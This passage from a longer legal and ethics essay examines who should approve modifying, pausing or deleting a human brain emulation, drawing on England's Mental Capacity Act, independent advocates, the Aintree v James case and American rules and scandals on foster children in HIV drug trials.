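| Repair of a scanning error | Adding a connection that is visible in the scan but missing from the model | The guardian, after an independent modeller has checked the evidence |
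| Relief of distress | Weakening an overactive fear response | The guardian for a short trial, a court for a lasting change |
| Change that suits the experimenter | Simplifying the model to save computing time | Nobody, unless a court finds it worth making for the emulation's sake alone |
| Change to memory or character | Erasing ten years of memories, or making a stubborn person agreeable | A court, after an independent representative has argued the case against it |

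This division would be suitable once the techniques were familiar. Every change to the first emulations would be an experiment, so under a rule like Florida's on experimental procedures, a judge would have to consider each change.

Repair is the easiest kind of modification to justify because it resembles treating a malfunction. But a laboratory could call almost anything a repair. Engineers would have to guess much of a human emulation's chemistry, often with no record of the right settings, and they might choose whichever settings made the emulation quiet. They should have to support a repair with evidence that does not depend on liking the result, such as the scan or a recording from the donor's lifetime. Even a real repair can be complicated if it comes late. If an emulation has lived for five years with an error that made it unusually bold, correcting the error would change its character.

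A change meant to relieve an emulation's distress might remove the signs of distress but leave the feeling. Silencing its cries, for example, would please the people who had to listen to them even if the emulation still suffered. Modellers should first try changing the emulation's surroundings. If they then modify the emulation itself, they would need to show that activity linked to the distress had also fallen.

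The closest parallel to Ashley's case is a change that makes an emulation cheaper to run. Suppose a husband can pay for only half the computing his wife's emulation needs, and the laboratory offers to remove enough detail to halve the cost. Like Ashley's parents, he could say that she has to become smaller to stay with him. He might be sincere, and the emulation might be better off simplified than deleted, but it could instead be paused and stored at little cost. The laboratory would also be altering the emulation's mind to make up for a shortage of money. La Forest's rule seems right here: the benefit to others cannot count in favour of the change, although it need not count against it.

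Many changes will belong to more than one kind. Such a change should need the strictest approval that any part of it requires, judged by its likely effects as well as its purpose. This rule is stricter than the Australian exception for by-products, under which a laboratory could erase half an emulation's memories without a hearing if it did so while repairing something else.

Changes to character are also harder to judge afterwards. After most treatments, doctors can ask the patient whether she is glad to have been treated. An emulation that the laboratory has made more agreeable will probably say yes, but it may say so because of the change. That answer would therefore be weak evidence that the change was right, and the court would have to rely on what the donor valued and how the emulation behaved before the change.

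### Whether a saved copy makes a change reversible

La Forest refused to authorize Eve's sterilization partly because it would be irreversible. A laboratory could save an emulation's complete state before changing it, and might argue that his reasoning therefore doesn't apply.

The saved copy protects the emulation as it was before the change. But restoring it stops the altered emulation, unless the laboratory runs both, and the harm grows with the time since the change. After an hour, the loss is much like a patient forgetting the hour before an operation, which few people would object to if it avoided a permanent injury. After a year, the altered emulation may have friends, habits and plans. It may also have become able to decide for itself, and may refuse to be switched off so that its distressed predecessor can be restored. People who think of the two as one individual will see restoration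 as withdrawing a treatment, while others will see one individual dying so that another can resume. The law can require a new decision, made by the altered emulation or on its behalf, without settling which view is right.

The length of the trial should be fixed before it starts. For the first hour or day, the guardian could restore the saved copy on his own authority if the change went badly. After that, restoring it should need the same approval as deletion, unless the laboratory can pause the altered emulation and keep both versions.

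Saved copies also make it tempting to experiment instead of preparing carefully, because a laboratory can always restore the earlier version. It might try two hundred settings in a week and keep the best. The emulation would have lived through the other 199 but would not remember them, so it could never complain. A guardian who approves a trial should therefore approve the number of attempts as well as the length of the trial, and should see the record of each attempt.

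### Who could approve the change to Ruth's emulation

The laboratory's modification would relieve distress but might erase memories, so under this scheme only a court could approve it. Ruth's husband could not, even if the law treated him as her next of kin. His interests are also harder to predict than those of Ashley's parents. He wants the emulation's company, and the memories at risk may include memories of their marriage, so he might resist a treatment that would benefit the emulation. Ruth's form supports neither side because it covers running the emulation but not changing it.

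The case for the change is still stronger than the case for sterilising Eve. La Forest found no evidence that Eve's health would suffer without the operation, while Ruth's emulation is in distress for a third of its running time. He would probably have accepted relieving that distress as a medical purpose. But he required the treatment to be necessary, and erasing memories is not necessary if better lighting or one corrected parameter would relieve the distress.

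A judge could adapt the conditions from *Hayes*. The laboratory would have to prove that the emulation cannot decide and is unlikely to become able to soon, that the distress is real, that milder measures have failed, that this method disturbs the fewest memories and that no better one is close. The last condition protected Edith Hayes, the girl in that case, because waiting did her little harm. Ruth's emulation can stay paused with almost no harm to itself, so a judge could always find that science might improve and never let it wake. To prevent this, the judge should set a date after which the laboratory may try the best method available.

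If he approved a trial, a change that might clear the confusion should come before one that only brings calm, because an emulation that could hold an explanation in mind might be able to decide about its own memories. If it could, the guardian would have to ask it about any further change, and the court's approval would no longer be enough.

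## Research consultees and independent advocates under England's Mental Capacity Act

Florida and Washington rely mostly on a guardian and a judge to decide for a patient who lacks capacity, while England and Wales divide the responsibility among more people. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a committee approves research, and a relative or friend advises whether a particular patient would have taken part. A doctor or social worker usually decides about treatment and care, and an advocate may speak for the patient but does not make the decision.

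In England, relatives have no general power to consent for an adult. An adult who has capacity can appoint an attorney to make health decisions for her if she later loses it. The Court of Protection, which hears disputes under the Act, can appoint a deputy, the nearest English equivalent of a guardian. If she has neither an attorney nor a deputy, the person proposing to treat her normally decides. The Act protects that person if they have followed its rules and reasonably believe they are acting in her best interests.

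The Act as it stands would not cover Ruth's emulation, because it applies only to persons. If Parliament extended it to emulations, their age would matter, because the Act applies mainly to people aged 16 or over. Ruth's emulation is over 70 if it is Ruth, but if it is a new person it may be three weeks old, and the law on children would apply instead.

### Consultees in research

Before doing intrusive research on people who cannot consent, a researcher must get approval from an ethics committee. Research is "intrusive" if it would need the consent of a subject able to give it. The study must concern the condition that impairs the subject, and it must be likely to work better than a study confined to people who can consent. It must also either offer her some benefit in proportion to its burdens, or seek knowledge about her condition while posing negligible risk and interfering little with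 her freedom or privacy.

That last condition would rule out much of what a laboratory might want to do with a damaged emulation. Trying out settings on it to make the next emulation work better would be research for knowledge alone, and the risk would not be negligible.

The researcher must then look for a consultee, someone who cares for the person or takes an interest in her welfare and is not paid to do so. Official guidance calls this a personal consultee. If the researcher can't find one, he must choose a nominated consultee, who has no connection with the project.

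The researcher must ask the consultee whether the person should take part in the study, and what her wishes and feelings about it would probably be if she had capacity. Only the advice about her wishes can bind the researcher, who must leave her out or withdraw her if the consultee thinks she would have refused. If the consultee thinks she would have agreed but advises against taking part, the researcher need not follow that advice.

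A consultee gives advice, not consent. The research is lawful because a committee approved it and the researcher kept to the Act's conditions, so the researcher remains answerable for including someone even if a relative has signed. This arrangement may also be easier on the relative. A husband, for example, has to say what his wife was like but does not have to volunteer her. The arrangement fits Johansson and Broström's argument that wrongly enrolling someone is usually worse than wrongly leaving them out.

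The person herself can also stop her part in the research. Researchers may not do anything she appears to object to, whether by resisting or in some other way, unless they are protecting her from harm or relieving pain or discomfort. They may not go against a statement she has made if they know of it and she has not withdrawn it. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, they must withdraw her without delay. They may continue a treatment she was receiving in the study if stopping it would put her health at significant risk.

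### Legal representatives in medicines trials

The Health Research Authority's *Mental Capacity Act* guidance says that these rules do not apply to clinical trials of medicines. Separate regulations, made in 2004 and heavily amended from April 2026, govern those trials. Under them, a legal representative, unlike a consultee, gives or refuses consent. The representative is normally a relative or friend with no connection to the trial. If nobody suitable is available, the patient's own doctor or someone the hospital nominates can act, provided they are also unconnected with the trial.

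A legal representative's consent stands for what the clinical trials regulations call the patient's "presumed will", so the representative has more power than a consultee. The patient seems to have less power than she would under the Act, because the 2004 text requires the investigator only to consider her refusal, even if she can form an opinion. The difference comes more from history than from principle, since the regulations began as Britain's way of applying a European directive.

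The distinction between a relative who advises and one who consents would make little sense for an emulation. A laboratory could calm Ruth's emulation by turning down a parameter or by simulating the effect of a sedative, and the two changes might be identical in the software. The relative's role should not depend on how the laboratory describes the change.

### The best-interests checklist and the case of David James

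For treatment and care, section 4 of the Act sets out how the decision maker must work out what is in the person's best interests. He may not rely merely on her age, appearance, condition or behaviour. He must consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and help her take part in the decision as far as she can. He must take account of her beliefs and values and her past and present wishes and feelings, particularly anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. Where practicable, he must consult those who care for her or take an interest in her welfare. If he is deciding whether to sustain her life, he must not be motivated by a desire to bring about her death.

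The checklist doesn't rank these considerations. An American proxy would usually start from substituted judgment, but English law treats the person's likely choice as evidence of what is best for her. A formal advance decision is the exception, because a valid refusal of treatment binds the doctors. An advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if her life is at risk.

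The leading case on life-sustaining treatment is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). David James entered hospital in May 2012, developed an infection and needed a ventilator. He later had a stroke, and after July his doctors thought he could no longer make decisions about treatment. But he seemed to recognise his wife, family and friends and to enjoy their visits. In September the hospital asked the Court of Protection to declare that withholding certain painful or invasive treatments, such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation, would be in his best interests if he got worse. His family believed he enjoyed his life as it was and would want it to continue.

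The trial judge refused. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision on 21 December, when James was much more ill, and James died ten days later. The UK Supreme Court let his widow appeal anyway. It held that the trial judge had been right on the evidence he heard, and that the Court of Appeal, on later evidence, had reached the right result but partly for the wrong reasons. The Court of Appeal's errors were to treat "recovery" as recovery from the threat of death and to ask what a reasonable patient would want.

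Lady Hale, who wrote the only judgment, began from a strong presumption that it is in a person's best interests to stay alive. She held that treatment isn't futile if it lets a patient resume a quality of life he would think worthwhile, even if it does nothing for the underlying disease. The decision maker has to ask what this patient's attitude to the treatment would be. She said the trial judge had been right to give great weight to James's close family life.

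Hale also said the basic question is whether giving the treatment is in the patient's best interests, not whether withholding it is lawful. If running an emulation counts as treatment, whoever runs it must be able to justify continuing. But a finding that it should stop running would not by itself justify deleting its saved state, which is a further act.

She added that a patient may refuse a treatment but cannot order a doctor to give it, and that a court deciding for him has no greater power. Under that rule, no court could make an unwilling laboratory run an emulation. This seems too generous to the laboratory, which, unlike a hospital, created its patient. A legislature could at least require the laboratory to keep the saved state until someone else agreed to take it.

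### What an Independent Mental Capacity Advocate does

Most patients who cannot decide for themselves have a relative who will question the doctor on their behalf. Parliament created the Independent Mental Capacity Advocate for those who do not. Among these people, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* mention older people with dementia who have lost contact with all their friends and family, and people with severe learning disabilities who have spent long periods in institutions.

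An NHS body must instruct an advocate before it provides serious medical treatment to someone who lacks capacity and has nobody appropriate to consult except paid staff. The same duty applies when the NHS or a local council plans to place such a person in hospital for more than 28 days or in other accommodation for more than eight weeks. Advocates also have a role when a hospital or care home deprives someone of her liberty. An advocate is optional for care reviews and abuse investigations, but in abuse cases a person may have one even if she has relatives. Doctors may give urgent treatment without waiting for an advocate.

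*The Seventh Year of the Independent Mental Capacity Advocacy (IMCA) Service* (Gordon, 2015), the government's annual report, describes the advocate's work in four stages. She gathers information, works out what the person would want and which options nobody has considered, and presents her findings to the decision maker. Finally, if she cannot settle a disagreement informally, she may challenge the decision through a complaints procedure or try to take it to the Court of Protection. She may meet the person in private and examine health and care records. The decision maker must take her report into account but need not follow it.

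One of Gordon's examples is B, who had lost a dangerous amount of weight, partly because a sibling was bullying her. The professionals agreed that going home would put her at risk. B was so distressed about leaving her family that her advocate asked them to meet again with B in the room, and they then let her go home with extra care and a review after six weeks. The advocate had to make sure that the people deciding knew how badly B wanted to go home, whether or not she believed home was safe. The example comes from an official report, which would naturally pick cases that went well.

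This resolves part, but not all, of the problem the Schindlers identified in Florida, where one man had to be both neutral investigator and advocate. Another of Gordon's examples is C, a man with severe autism and a terror of hospitals, who had a growth that needed investigating. His advocate could not speak to him and argued that staff should sedate him at home and take him to an operating theatre cleared for his arrival. She was probably right, and C recovered at home, but she was arguing for his interests against the only preference he had shown.

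### How often people who need an advocate get one

Seven pilot advocacy services took cases between January 2006 and March 2007. Of their 127 referrals from hospitals, 98 concerned where a patient would live after discharge and 29 serious medical treatment. National figures later showed a similar pattern.

| Type of decision | Referrals, 2007/08 | Referrals, 2013/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Change of accommodation | 3,320 | 5,392 |
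| Deprivation of liberty | 0 | 2,342 |
| Serious medical treatment | 733 | 2,132 |
| Investigation of abuse or neglect | 728 | 1,730 |
| Care review | 204 | 1,161 |
| Not recorded | 311 | 544 |
| Total | 5,296 | 13,301 |

These figures are old because the national database and annual reports ended around 2014, as Mercer complains in *Advocacy*. They are also uncertain, since Gordon acknowledged concerns about how complete and reliable the database was.

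Missed referrals are hard to count, but there were clearly many. In 2013/14 councils closed about 24,000 abuse investigations involving adults who lacked capacity, and advocates took part in about 7%. Advocates were optional in these cases, so the low figure need not mean that anyone broke the law. But where councils recorded what support the person had, only about half had help from an advocate, relative or friend.

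Hospital doctors made few referrals. Their referrals about serious treatment made up around 6% of the total, and advocates told the government that clinicians often did not understand the advocates' role. People with dementia accounted for 42% of all referrals but only 21% of those about serious treatment. Gordon thought doctors might be giving less consideration to the capacity of patients with dementia, though she also suggested that people with learning disabilities may face more of these treatments.

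A person's chance of getting an advocate also depended on where they lived. Leeds recorded 425 referrals, while Birmingham, a larger city, recorded 335. Durham recorded one, which looks more like missing data than a lack of referrals. Local Government Lawyer's *What now for deprivations of liberty?* reported that differences in population could not explain the disparities between councils. When Mercer's firm later asked councils what proportion of people facing deprivation of liberty had an advocate, one council answered 0.17% and another 70%.

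It is much less clear whether advocates improve decisions. The database used to include questions for advocates about whether their involvement had significantly affected the outcome and whether the outcome reflected the client's wishes. In 2015 the government told them to stop answering these questions, to save time.

### Objections to the service

The most serious weakness is that the person who wants to make the decision also decides whether to call the advocate. A doctor who doesn't know about the service, or finds it a nuisance, can fail to refer the patient, and the patient cannot complain. Defenders can reply that referrals more than doubled in six years and that staff needed time to learn the rules. Community Care's *Independant advocates and the Mental Capacity Act* quotes an early manager whose team spent a lot of time turning away unsuitable cases. But training has to start again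 with every new doctor, so a duty that depends on the decision maker remembering it will always miss people.

Councils also pay for much of the scrutiny they receive. Local authorities commission the advocacy service in England, according to the official guide, *Making decisions*. Social workers made the decision in 7,144 of the cases in 2013/14, and councils employ most social workers. The usual reply is that councils hire separate organisations and that, under the Act, an advocate should as far as practicable be independent of whoever is responsible for the decision. Advocates may well be as blunt as they should be, but Mercer, whose firm works in advocacy and would gain from better funding, fears that councils short of money quietly refer fewer people.

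Some critics want the service to reach patients who have families. *Is there a broader role for Independent Mental Capacity Advocates*, a study of critical care, suggests that relatives in shock may not be the best people to speak for a patient. A family could reasonably resent a stranger at the bedside, and it usually knows far more about the patient than the stranger does. That is a good reason to keep listening to the family, but it does not show that the family can also do the advocate's job.

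Others object that an advocate who cannot make the decision is too weak. It seems better to strengthen her ability to delay a decision and take it to court than to let her make it. If she made the decision, she would become a guardian, and the patient would again have nobody to argue with the person in charge. The UN disability committee would object more radically that nobody should decide by best interests. It would find an advocate who only represents the person's wishes the easiest part of the English system to accept.

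### When contentment counts as consent

Under a test the UK Supreme Court set in 2014, a person who could not consent to her care was deprived of her liberty if her carers supervised and controlled her continuously and she was not free to leave. An emulation cannot leave the machine it runs on, and almost any emulation would have met this test. The law required an independent assessment for anyone who met it, and an advocate if that person had nobody suitable to consult.

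In June 2026 the Supreme Court abandoned the previous test for deprivation of liberty. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Overhauls Deprivation Of Liberty Test In Landmark Judgment* (2026) explains that courts must now consider the nature, purpose and effects of the restrictions. It also reports that, under the ruling, someone without capacity may validly consent to her living arrangements by showing that she is content with them. The government has promised more guidance but announced no new legislation, according to Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* (2026).

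The old test had overwhelmed the system. *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards England 2024 to 2025* reports that applications rose from 13,038 in 2013/14 to 364,900 in 2024/25, when decisions took an average of 126 days against a statutory limit of 21. Contented care-home residents gain little from an assessment after such a long wait.

The new rule would be dangerous for an emulation. A care home can make a resident comfortable, but a laboratory might be able to make an emulation content by changing a number. If apparent happiness released the laboratory from outside scrutiny, the laboratory would have a strong reason to make that change first. An emulation's contentment should count in favour of its situation only after someone has checked the record of modifications and found nothing that would explain the contentment.

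### Records and private meetings for an emulation's advocate

An advocate for an emulation should have a stronger position than an advocate in England does. Appointment should be automatic, whether or not the donor left relatives, much as American rules require an advocate for some foster children who take part in research.

Under section 35 of the Act, an advocate may examine only those records that the holder considers may be relevant. A laboratory would hold an emulation's records, so the advocate rather than the laboratory should decide which are relevant. She would need a log of every copy, run, pause and change of settings that names whoever ordered each one. The laboratory should send each entry to an outside body as it is made, because a log kept only on its own machines could be edited.

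Nobody could store all the activity in a model of a whole brain, so the advocate would need the right to request measurements in advance. She might ask the laboratory to record activity linked with fear during the emulation's next ten hours of running, then have an independent modeller compare it with what the emulation said. These records could reveal Ruth's private memories, including things she never told her family. The advocate should have a duty of confidence and examine only what her task requires.

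In a care home, an advocate can speak to someone privately once the staff leave the room. An emulation hears and speaks through the laboratory's equipment, so the laboratory could listen to every word. It could also choose a convenient starting state for the visit, as it could for a capacity test, or restore the emulation to its state from the hour before if the visit went badly. The advocate should arrive unannounced, choose which state to meet from the outside log, and hold the only key to the recording of the conversation. A court could still order her to produce the recording if someone accused her of steering the emulation's answers.

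### Notice and the power to hold up a decision

The advocate should receive enough notice to investigate before any modification or deletion. Two weeks might do for a small change and two months for deletion, though these periods are guesses. English law lets urgent treatment go ahead without an advocate. The exception for emulations should be much narrower, because in an emergency a laboratory can pause the emulation at once and tell the advocate afterwards.

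Notice should also cover decisions that look purely commercial. Gordon describes J, a man with a learning disability, epilepsy and diabetes whose care provider was not renewing its contract. The council usually awarded such contracts to the best-value bidder without consulting families. After J's advocate objected, the council let her and J's family meet the eight bidders that qualified. A laboratory that sold its emulations to a cheaper host, or let a storage contract lapse, could harm them as much as a bad modification would.

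An English advocate cannot stop a decision herself and must persuade the decision maker or a court. An advocate for an emulation should be able to demand a halt while a court decides. If she objects to a modification, the laboratory should suspend the modification and leave the emulation running, unless the emulation is in distress. If she objects to how the emulation is currently being treated, she should be able to have the emulation paused.

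An advocate who privately thought that emulations should not exist could abuse this power by pausing one after another and relying on the courts' backlog to keep them paused. Her halt should therefore lapse after a month unless a judge extends it, and other people should be able to ask the judge to lift it sooner. Deletion must remain prohibited after the halt lapses, however, since otherwise an emulation could be deleted because a court was slow. The advocate would also need the right to ask for a pause to end.

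### Paying for advocates and training them

A levy on every company that runs emulations could pay for advocates. If a public body collected the money and hired the advocates for fixed terms, no advocate's income would depend on pleasing one laboratory. The levy should rise with the number of copies, so that a company that makes a hundred emulations pays for representation for each of them. The fund should cover court applications separately, because an advocacy organisation might otherwise avoid a justified challenge that would use up its budget for the year.

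Charities could pay for the first advocates before any legislature acts. The Henry Smith Charity has funded 15 advocacy organisations in Britain, and Social Finance's *Independent advocacy for independent lives* reports what they learned. But grants are temporary, and an emulation might last for centuries. Companies that make emulations could also give to such a charity, provided they had no say in which advocates it supported.

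Under English guidance from 2015, a new advocate should ideally watch two cases before her formal training, and an experienced colleague should then accompany her on at least six. The first advocates for emulations would have no experienced colleagues to accompany them. Working with people who have severe brain injuries or very little speech would probably prepare them best, because they would need to notice small signs without reading too much into them. Academics with no company funding, if any can be found, could teach them to interpret logs.

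### Ruth's emulation under the English rules

If Parliament extended the Act to emulations, the sentence Ruth wrote would restrict research more than care. Researchers could not act against any statement she had made and not withdrawn, and such a statement needs no witness or special wording. As a refusal of life-sustaining treatment, the same sentence would not be binding, because she did not write that it applied even if her life was at risk, but it would still be important evidence of her wishes. The laboratory would therefore have a reason to describe its work as care, and the advocate should challenge that description if the main purpose was to learn from the emulation.

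For research, the laboratory would also choose the consultee. If it wanted to keep the emulation running for data, it could ask the husband, who would probably say that Ruth would have agreed. The Act requires only one consultee and has no rule for when two suitable people disagree. An ethics committee could fix this by requiring the laboratory to ask both men and not to proceed if either thinks Ruth would have refused.

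Under the English default, the laboratory would make decisions about care because it is proposing the treatment. With the family divided and the emulation's survival in question, the case should go to the Court of Protection. The judge would find some resemblance to James, who also enjoyed visits from someone he could no longer talk to properly. But James's family thought he would want to go on, while Ruth left a sentence suggesting she would not. After *Aintree*, the judge would have to ask whether Ruth herself would accept distress for a third of the time in exchange for the calmer hours, not whether most people would.

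Under the present rules, the emulation might not get an advocate, because it has two relatives whom the laboratory could consult. Disagreeing with the decision maker is not enough to make a relative unsuitable. The emulation should have an advocate here, because each man is arguing for an outcome he wants himself.

An automatically appointed advocate would meet the emulation when it is calm and when it is distressed, with and without the husband's voice. Suppose it often says "home" when it is calm. The husband hears a wish to be with him, and the brother hears a wish to be out of the laboratory. The word could also be a fragment that a badly set parameter keeps producing. The advocate should report the word, when it occurs and all three readings, and ask the modellers whether they can distinguish between the readings. If the laboratory scheduled its modification of the emulation before the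 modellers had answered, the advocate could delay it until a judge had read her report.

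## Independent advocates for foster children in American HIV trials

In England, people often had no advocate because the person making the decision was also responsible for requesting one. An American rule on research gives that duty to a review board instead. Since 1983, boards have had to require an advocate for children in state care who join certain studies, even if the children already have guardians. During the AIDS epidemic, researchers enrolled hundreds of foster children in drug trials, and the surviving records suggest that most had no advocate.

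### What the rule requires

The rule, 45 CFR 46.409, covers research that the federal health department conducts or funds, and the Food and Drug Administration adopted a matching rule in 2001. The current text of 46.409, eCFR's *Wards*, applies to children who are wards of "the state or any other agency, institution, or entity". Whether a ward needs an advocate depends on how the board classifies the study.

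| Type of study | What the board must find | Advocate for each ward |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The risk is no more than minimal | Not required |
| More than minimal risk, with a prospect of direct benefit to the child | The benefit justifies the risk and compares well with the alternatives | Not required |
| Slightly more than minimal risk, no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about the child's condition | Required |
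| Anything else that addresses a serious problem affecting children | The study is a reasonable opportunity to tackle the problem, and federal officials also approve it | Required |

In the last two categories, the study must also either concern the children's status as wards or take place in a setting, such as a hospital, where most of the children enrolled are not wards. This makes it harder for researchers to fill a risky study with children from an institution just because they are easy to recruit.

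The advocate must have suitable experience and agree to act in the child's best interests for as long as the child is in the study. She may not be associated with the research, the investigators or the organisation that acts as guardian. But a member of the review board may serve as advocate, so someone who voted to approve a study could then represent a child in it. One person may also act for several children.

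The rule gives the advocate no specific powers. An English advocate can examine records and challenge a decision, but the American rule does not authorize an advocate to do either, or to withdraw the child. Even the health department seemed unsure of the advocate's role. The House Committee on Ways and Means' *Protections for Foster Children Enrolled in Clinical Trials* (2007), the record of a hearing in May 2005, shows that a senior department official, Donald Young, thought the advocate was there to "make the decision for the child", although the rule leaves that decision to the child's parent or guardian.

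### The case for enrolling foster children

By 1989 between 16% and 22% of American children with AIDS were in foster care, often because the disease or drug abuse had killed or incapacitated their parents. Most state laws allowed foster children to receive only standard treatment, and no standard treatment for children with AIDS existed. Young cited a 1990 study that found that 69 of the 432 children in paediatric AIDS trials were in foster care. Nearly three times as many foster children were eligible but could not join, because nobody could get permission from a parent or guardian.

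Alan Fleischman, a paediatrician and ethicist who had worked in the Bronx, told the House Committee on Ways and Means that AIDS was then always fatal in children and killed a quarter of those infected by age five. Trials were the only way to get them the new drugs, so he thought leaving foster children out would have been unethical. Mark Kline, who ran trials in Texas, said in Relias Media's *HIV study involving foster children raises questions* that excluding them was "in fact, a death sentence".

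This is a strong argument for enrolling the children, but not for enrolling them without advocates. Fleischman testified that his own institution chose to appoint advocates, though the federal rule did not require it, and still enrolled foster children. A better objection is that appointing advocates takes time. New York's child welfare agency sometimes took months to approve a trial, and a sick infant could not always wait for another procedure. The city could have shortened the delay by keeping a list of trained advocates.

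### How many children had an advocate

In 2005 an Associated Press investigation, published by CBS News as *AIDS Drugs Tested On Foster Kids*, found that researchers in at least seven states had enrolled foster children in more than four dozen studies. Officials estimated that 5% to 10% of the 13,878 children in federally funded paediatric AIDS studies since the late 1980s were in foster care, or roughly 700 to 1,400 children.

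New York City could find records of an advocate for only 142 of its 465 foster children in AIDS drug trials, or 31%, although city policy required one for each child. Some of the others may have had advocates whose paperwork the city lost. Illinois officials believed that none of the nearly 200 foster children in such trials there had an advocate, although researchers had signed a document promising one for every ward. Johns Hopkins University and a children's hospital in Chicago also concluded that they had not provided any advocates.

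### Why the appointments were missed

Most boards never considered whom to appoint as an advocate, because they classified the trials as offering direct benefit. This was reasonable for many of the drugs, which had already helped adults, but it is less convincing for some other studies. Columbia University told federal investigators that four disputed studies all offered each child at risk a prospect of direct benefit. One was an early safety trial of experimental HIV vaccines in which some children received a placebo, and it is hard to see how the placebo could have directly benefited them.

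The ethicist Arthur Caplan told the Associated Press that the medical emergency made advocates more necessary, because researchers were under pressure and nobody knew how children would react to drugs that were often toxic to adults. Illinois had approved two or three foster children for a trial of dapsone, a drug meant to prevent a type of pneumonia. Significantly more children in the trial died on daily doses than on weekly ones. The researchers did not think the drug had directly caused the deaths, but they could not explain the difference.

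Many investigators did not know about the rule. Kline asked colleagues around the country, some with over twenty years' experience, and found none who had heard of an independent advocate. He also told Relias Media that the application forms had no question about whether a study would enroll foster children, so a board might approve a trial without knowing it included any.

New York and Illinois had both required more than the federal rule, but neither made sure that the advocates were appointed. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the trials, left the appointments to the boards and did not track them. Young could not tell Congress how many foster children were in trials or how many people had served as advocates, and he said his department did not routinely collect information from boards.

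### The federal investigation

After a complaint about the four Columbia studies, the Office for Human Research Protections (2005), the federal body that enforces the rules, found that the university's board had not obtained enough information about how researchers selected wards, who gave permission for them or what safeguards they had. It also found no evidence that the board had made the decisions the rules require for research on children, so Columbia was defending a classification that its board had apparently never recorded. Similarly, Bellevue Hospital told the Office for Human Research Protections (2006) that its board had approved one of the studies as offering direct benefit, but the minutes contained no such decision.

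The federal Office for Human Research Protections did not rule on whether Columbia's classification was correct, so it never decided whether the children should have had advocates. In its final letter to Columbia, the office (2006) accepted the university's new forms and policies and took no further action. It had also asked about current research on children. From a list of 441 studies, it picked out 17 that the board had approved, or might have approved, in a category requiring advocates for wards. Columbia replied that none of the 17 had enrolled a ward. This check could not reveal a ward in a study that the board had wrongly put in a category that did not require advocates.

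The missing question, whether a site plans to enroll wards, is easy for boards to ask at the start. WCG, a commercial review company, asks it on its application forms, and a site that plans to enroll wards may have to supply a plan for appointing advocates, according to the company's *Special Considerations for Enrollment of Wards of the State*.

### What the Vera Institute found about harm

New York City asked the Vera Institute of Justice, a non-profit research organisation, to investigate the trials, and Vera kept editorial control of the report. In *The Experiences of New York City Foster Children in HIV/AIDS Clinical Trials*, Ross, Lifflander and colleagues (2009) identified 532 foster children who took part in 88 trials and observational studies between 1985 and 2005. The city's own figure of 465 is lower, probably because it covers fewer years.

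Eighty of the 532 children died while in foster care, 25 of them while enrolled in a drug trial. Vera's medical staff did not find that a trial drug had directly caused any of these deaths, and city health data suggested, though not conclusively, that being in a study did not raise a child's risk of dying. Some children had serious side effects, such as severe anaemia or reduced liver function, and doctors often adjusted the treatment. Vera found no evidence for the allegation that the city had taken children from parents who refused to let them join a trial. Enrolment rates also suggested that researchers had not singled out foster children.

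The investigators did find many breaches of the rules on consent and approval:

- Sixty-four children took part in drug trials that the city's medical panel had never reviewed, although 13 of those enrolments came before the child entered foster care.
- The city's files lacked a signed consent form for 21% of the enrolments in drug trials that took place during foster care.
- In at least seven enrolments, the person who signed had no legal authority to do so.
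- In at least two cases, the files indicated that someone had ignored the parents' wishes.
- At least six advocates had ties to the institution running the trial or to a child welfare agency that the federal rule forbids.

Vera based its conclusions about harm mainly on child welfare files, and some part of the file was missing for 30% of the children. New York State's health department cited confidentiality laws and refused to let Ross and colleagues see medical or research records, so they could not establish how common or severe the side effects were, or whether the hospitals held the missing consent forms.

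Nobody knows whether advocates would have made the children healthier. When the committee's chairman asked Young whether children with advocates had done better, Young said he knew of no information on the subject and did not expect a difference. He may be right about survival, but an advocate could have noticed an invalid signature or a parent's refusal at the time, and her notes would have given later investigators another source.

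### Adults who lack capacity

Federal rules do not require an independent advocate for an adult who cannot consent to research. Boards must include additional safeguards for vulnerable subjects, and may choose an advocate as one of them. Normally the researcher needs consent only from a "legally authorized representative", a person or body that the applicable law, usually state law, allows to consent to the procedures for the subject. If no law covers this, the institution may accept whoever can consent to the subject's ordinary medical care under its own policy. A state could in principle give the authority to consent to a committee, which is roughly what Rothblatt proposed for digital minds.

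Section 24178 of California's Health and Safety Code allows proxy consent only for experiments related to the subject's cognitive impairment, lack of capacity, or serious or life-threatening condition. Outside emergency rooms, the possible proxies are, in order, an agent the person appointed, a conservator or guardian with authority over health care, the spouse or domestic partner, adult children, a custodial parent, siblings and more distant relatives. A proxy's refusal prevails over consent from anyone of equal or lower rank. The proxy must follow the person's known wishes, or her best interests if her wishes are unknown. No proxy may consent if the person expresses dissent or resistance.

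An adult whose relative consents for them has fewer independent checks than a foster child in California, who needs a judge's order to enter a medical experiment, according to CBS News. A relative usually knows the adult better than a state agency knows a child, which partly justifies the difference. But nobody has to confirm that the relative understands the study or has considered what the adult would want.

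In 1978 the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, an advisory body created by Congress, reported on research involving people "institutionalized as mentally infirm". It recommended that review boards appoint "consent auditors" for some studies with more than minimal risk. An auditor would observe how researchers sought consent and check whether each subject consented, objected, or went along with the study without being able to consent. The health department published draft regulations that November but never made them final, later citing a lack of agreement on the proposals and arguing that its general rules were enough. An auditor would not have had an advocate's broader duty to pursue the subject's interests throughout the study, but would have been well placed to catch the unauthorised signatures that Vera found in New York.

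Current practice still relies heavily on the researchers. In their nine-step guide, Largent and colleagues advise researchers to assess capacity themselves rather than leave the judgment to relatives or doctors outside the team. That should make assessments more consistent, but it also means that the people who want to enroll a subject judge whether she can refuse. If she lacks capacity, the researchers look for a proxy, often by following state law on medical care. Review boards vary in how they handle proxy consent, and federal rules do not require an incapacitated adult's assent. None of the guide's steps involves an independent advocate.

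The guide also warns that someone with no proxy may find it hard or impossible to join a study. AIDS doctors complained that foster children faced the same problem. An appointed representative could sometimes let an isolated patient into a promising trial and then monitor what happened to her there.

### An advocate for Ruth's emulation

Ruth's emulation is neither a child nor a ward, so if American research rules covered emulations, the rules for adults would probably apply. In California her husband could consent to research on it if the law still counted him as its spouse. Her brother could not block him, because siblings rank below spouses. The husband would have to take into account the form Ruth signed, but nobody would check that he had. The emulation's distress might count as resistance, which would rule out the research, but the laboratory's own staff would decide whether it did.

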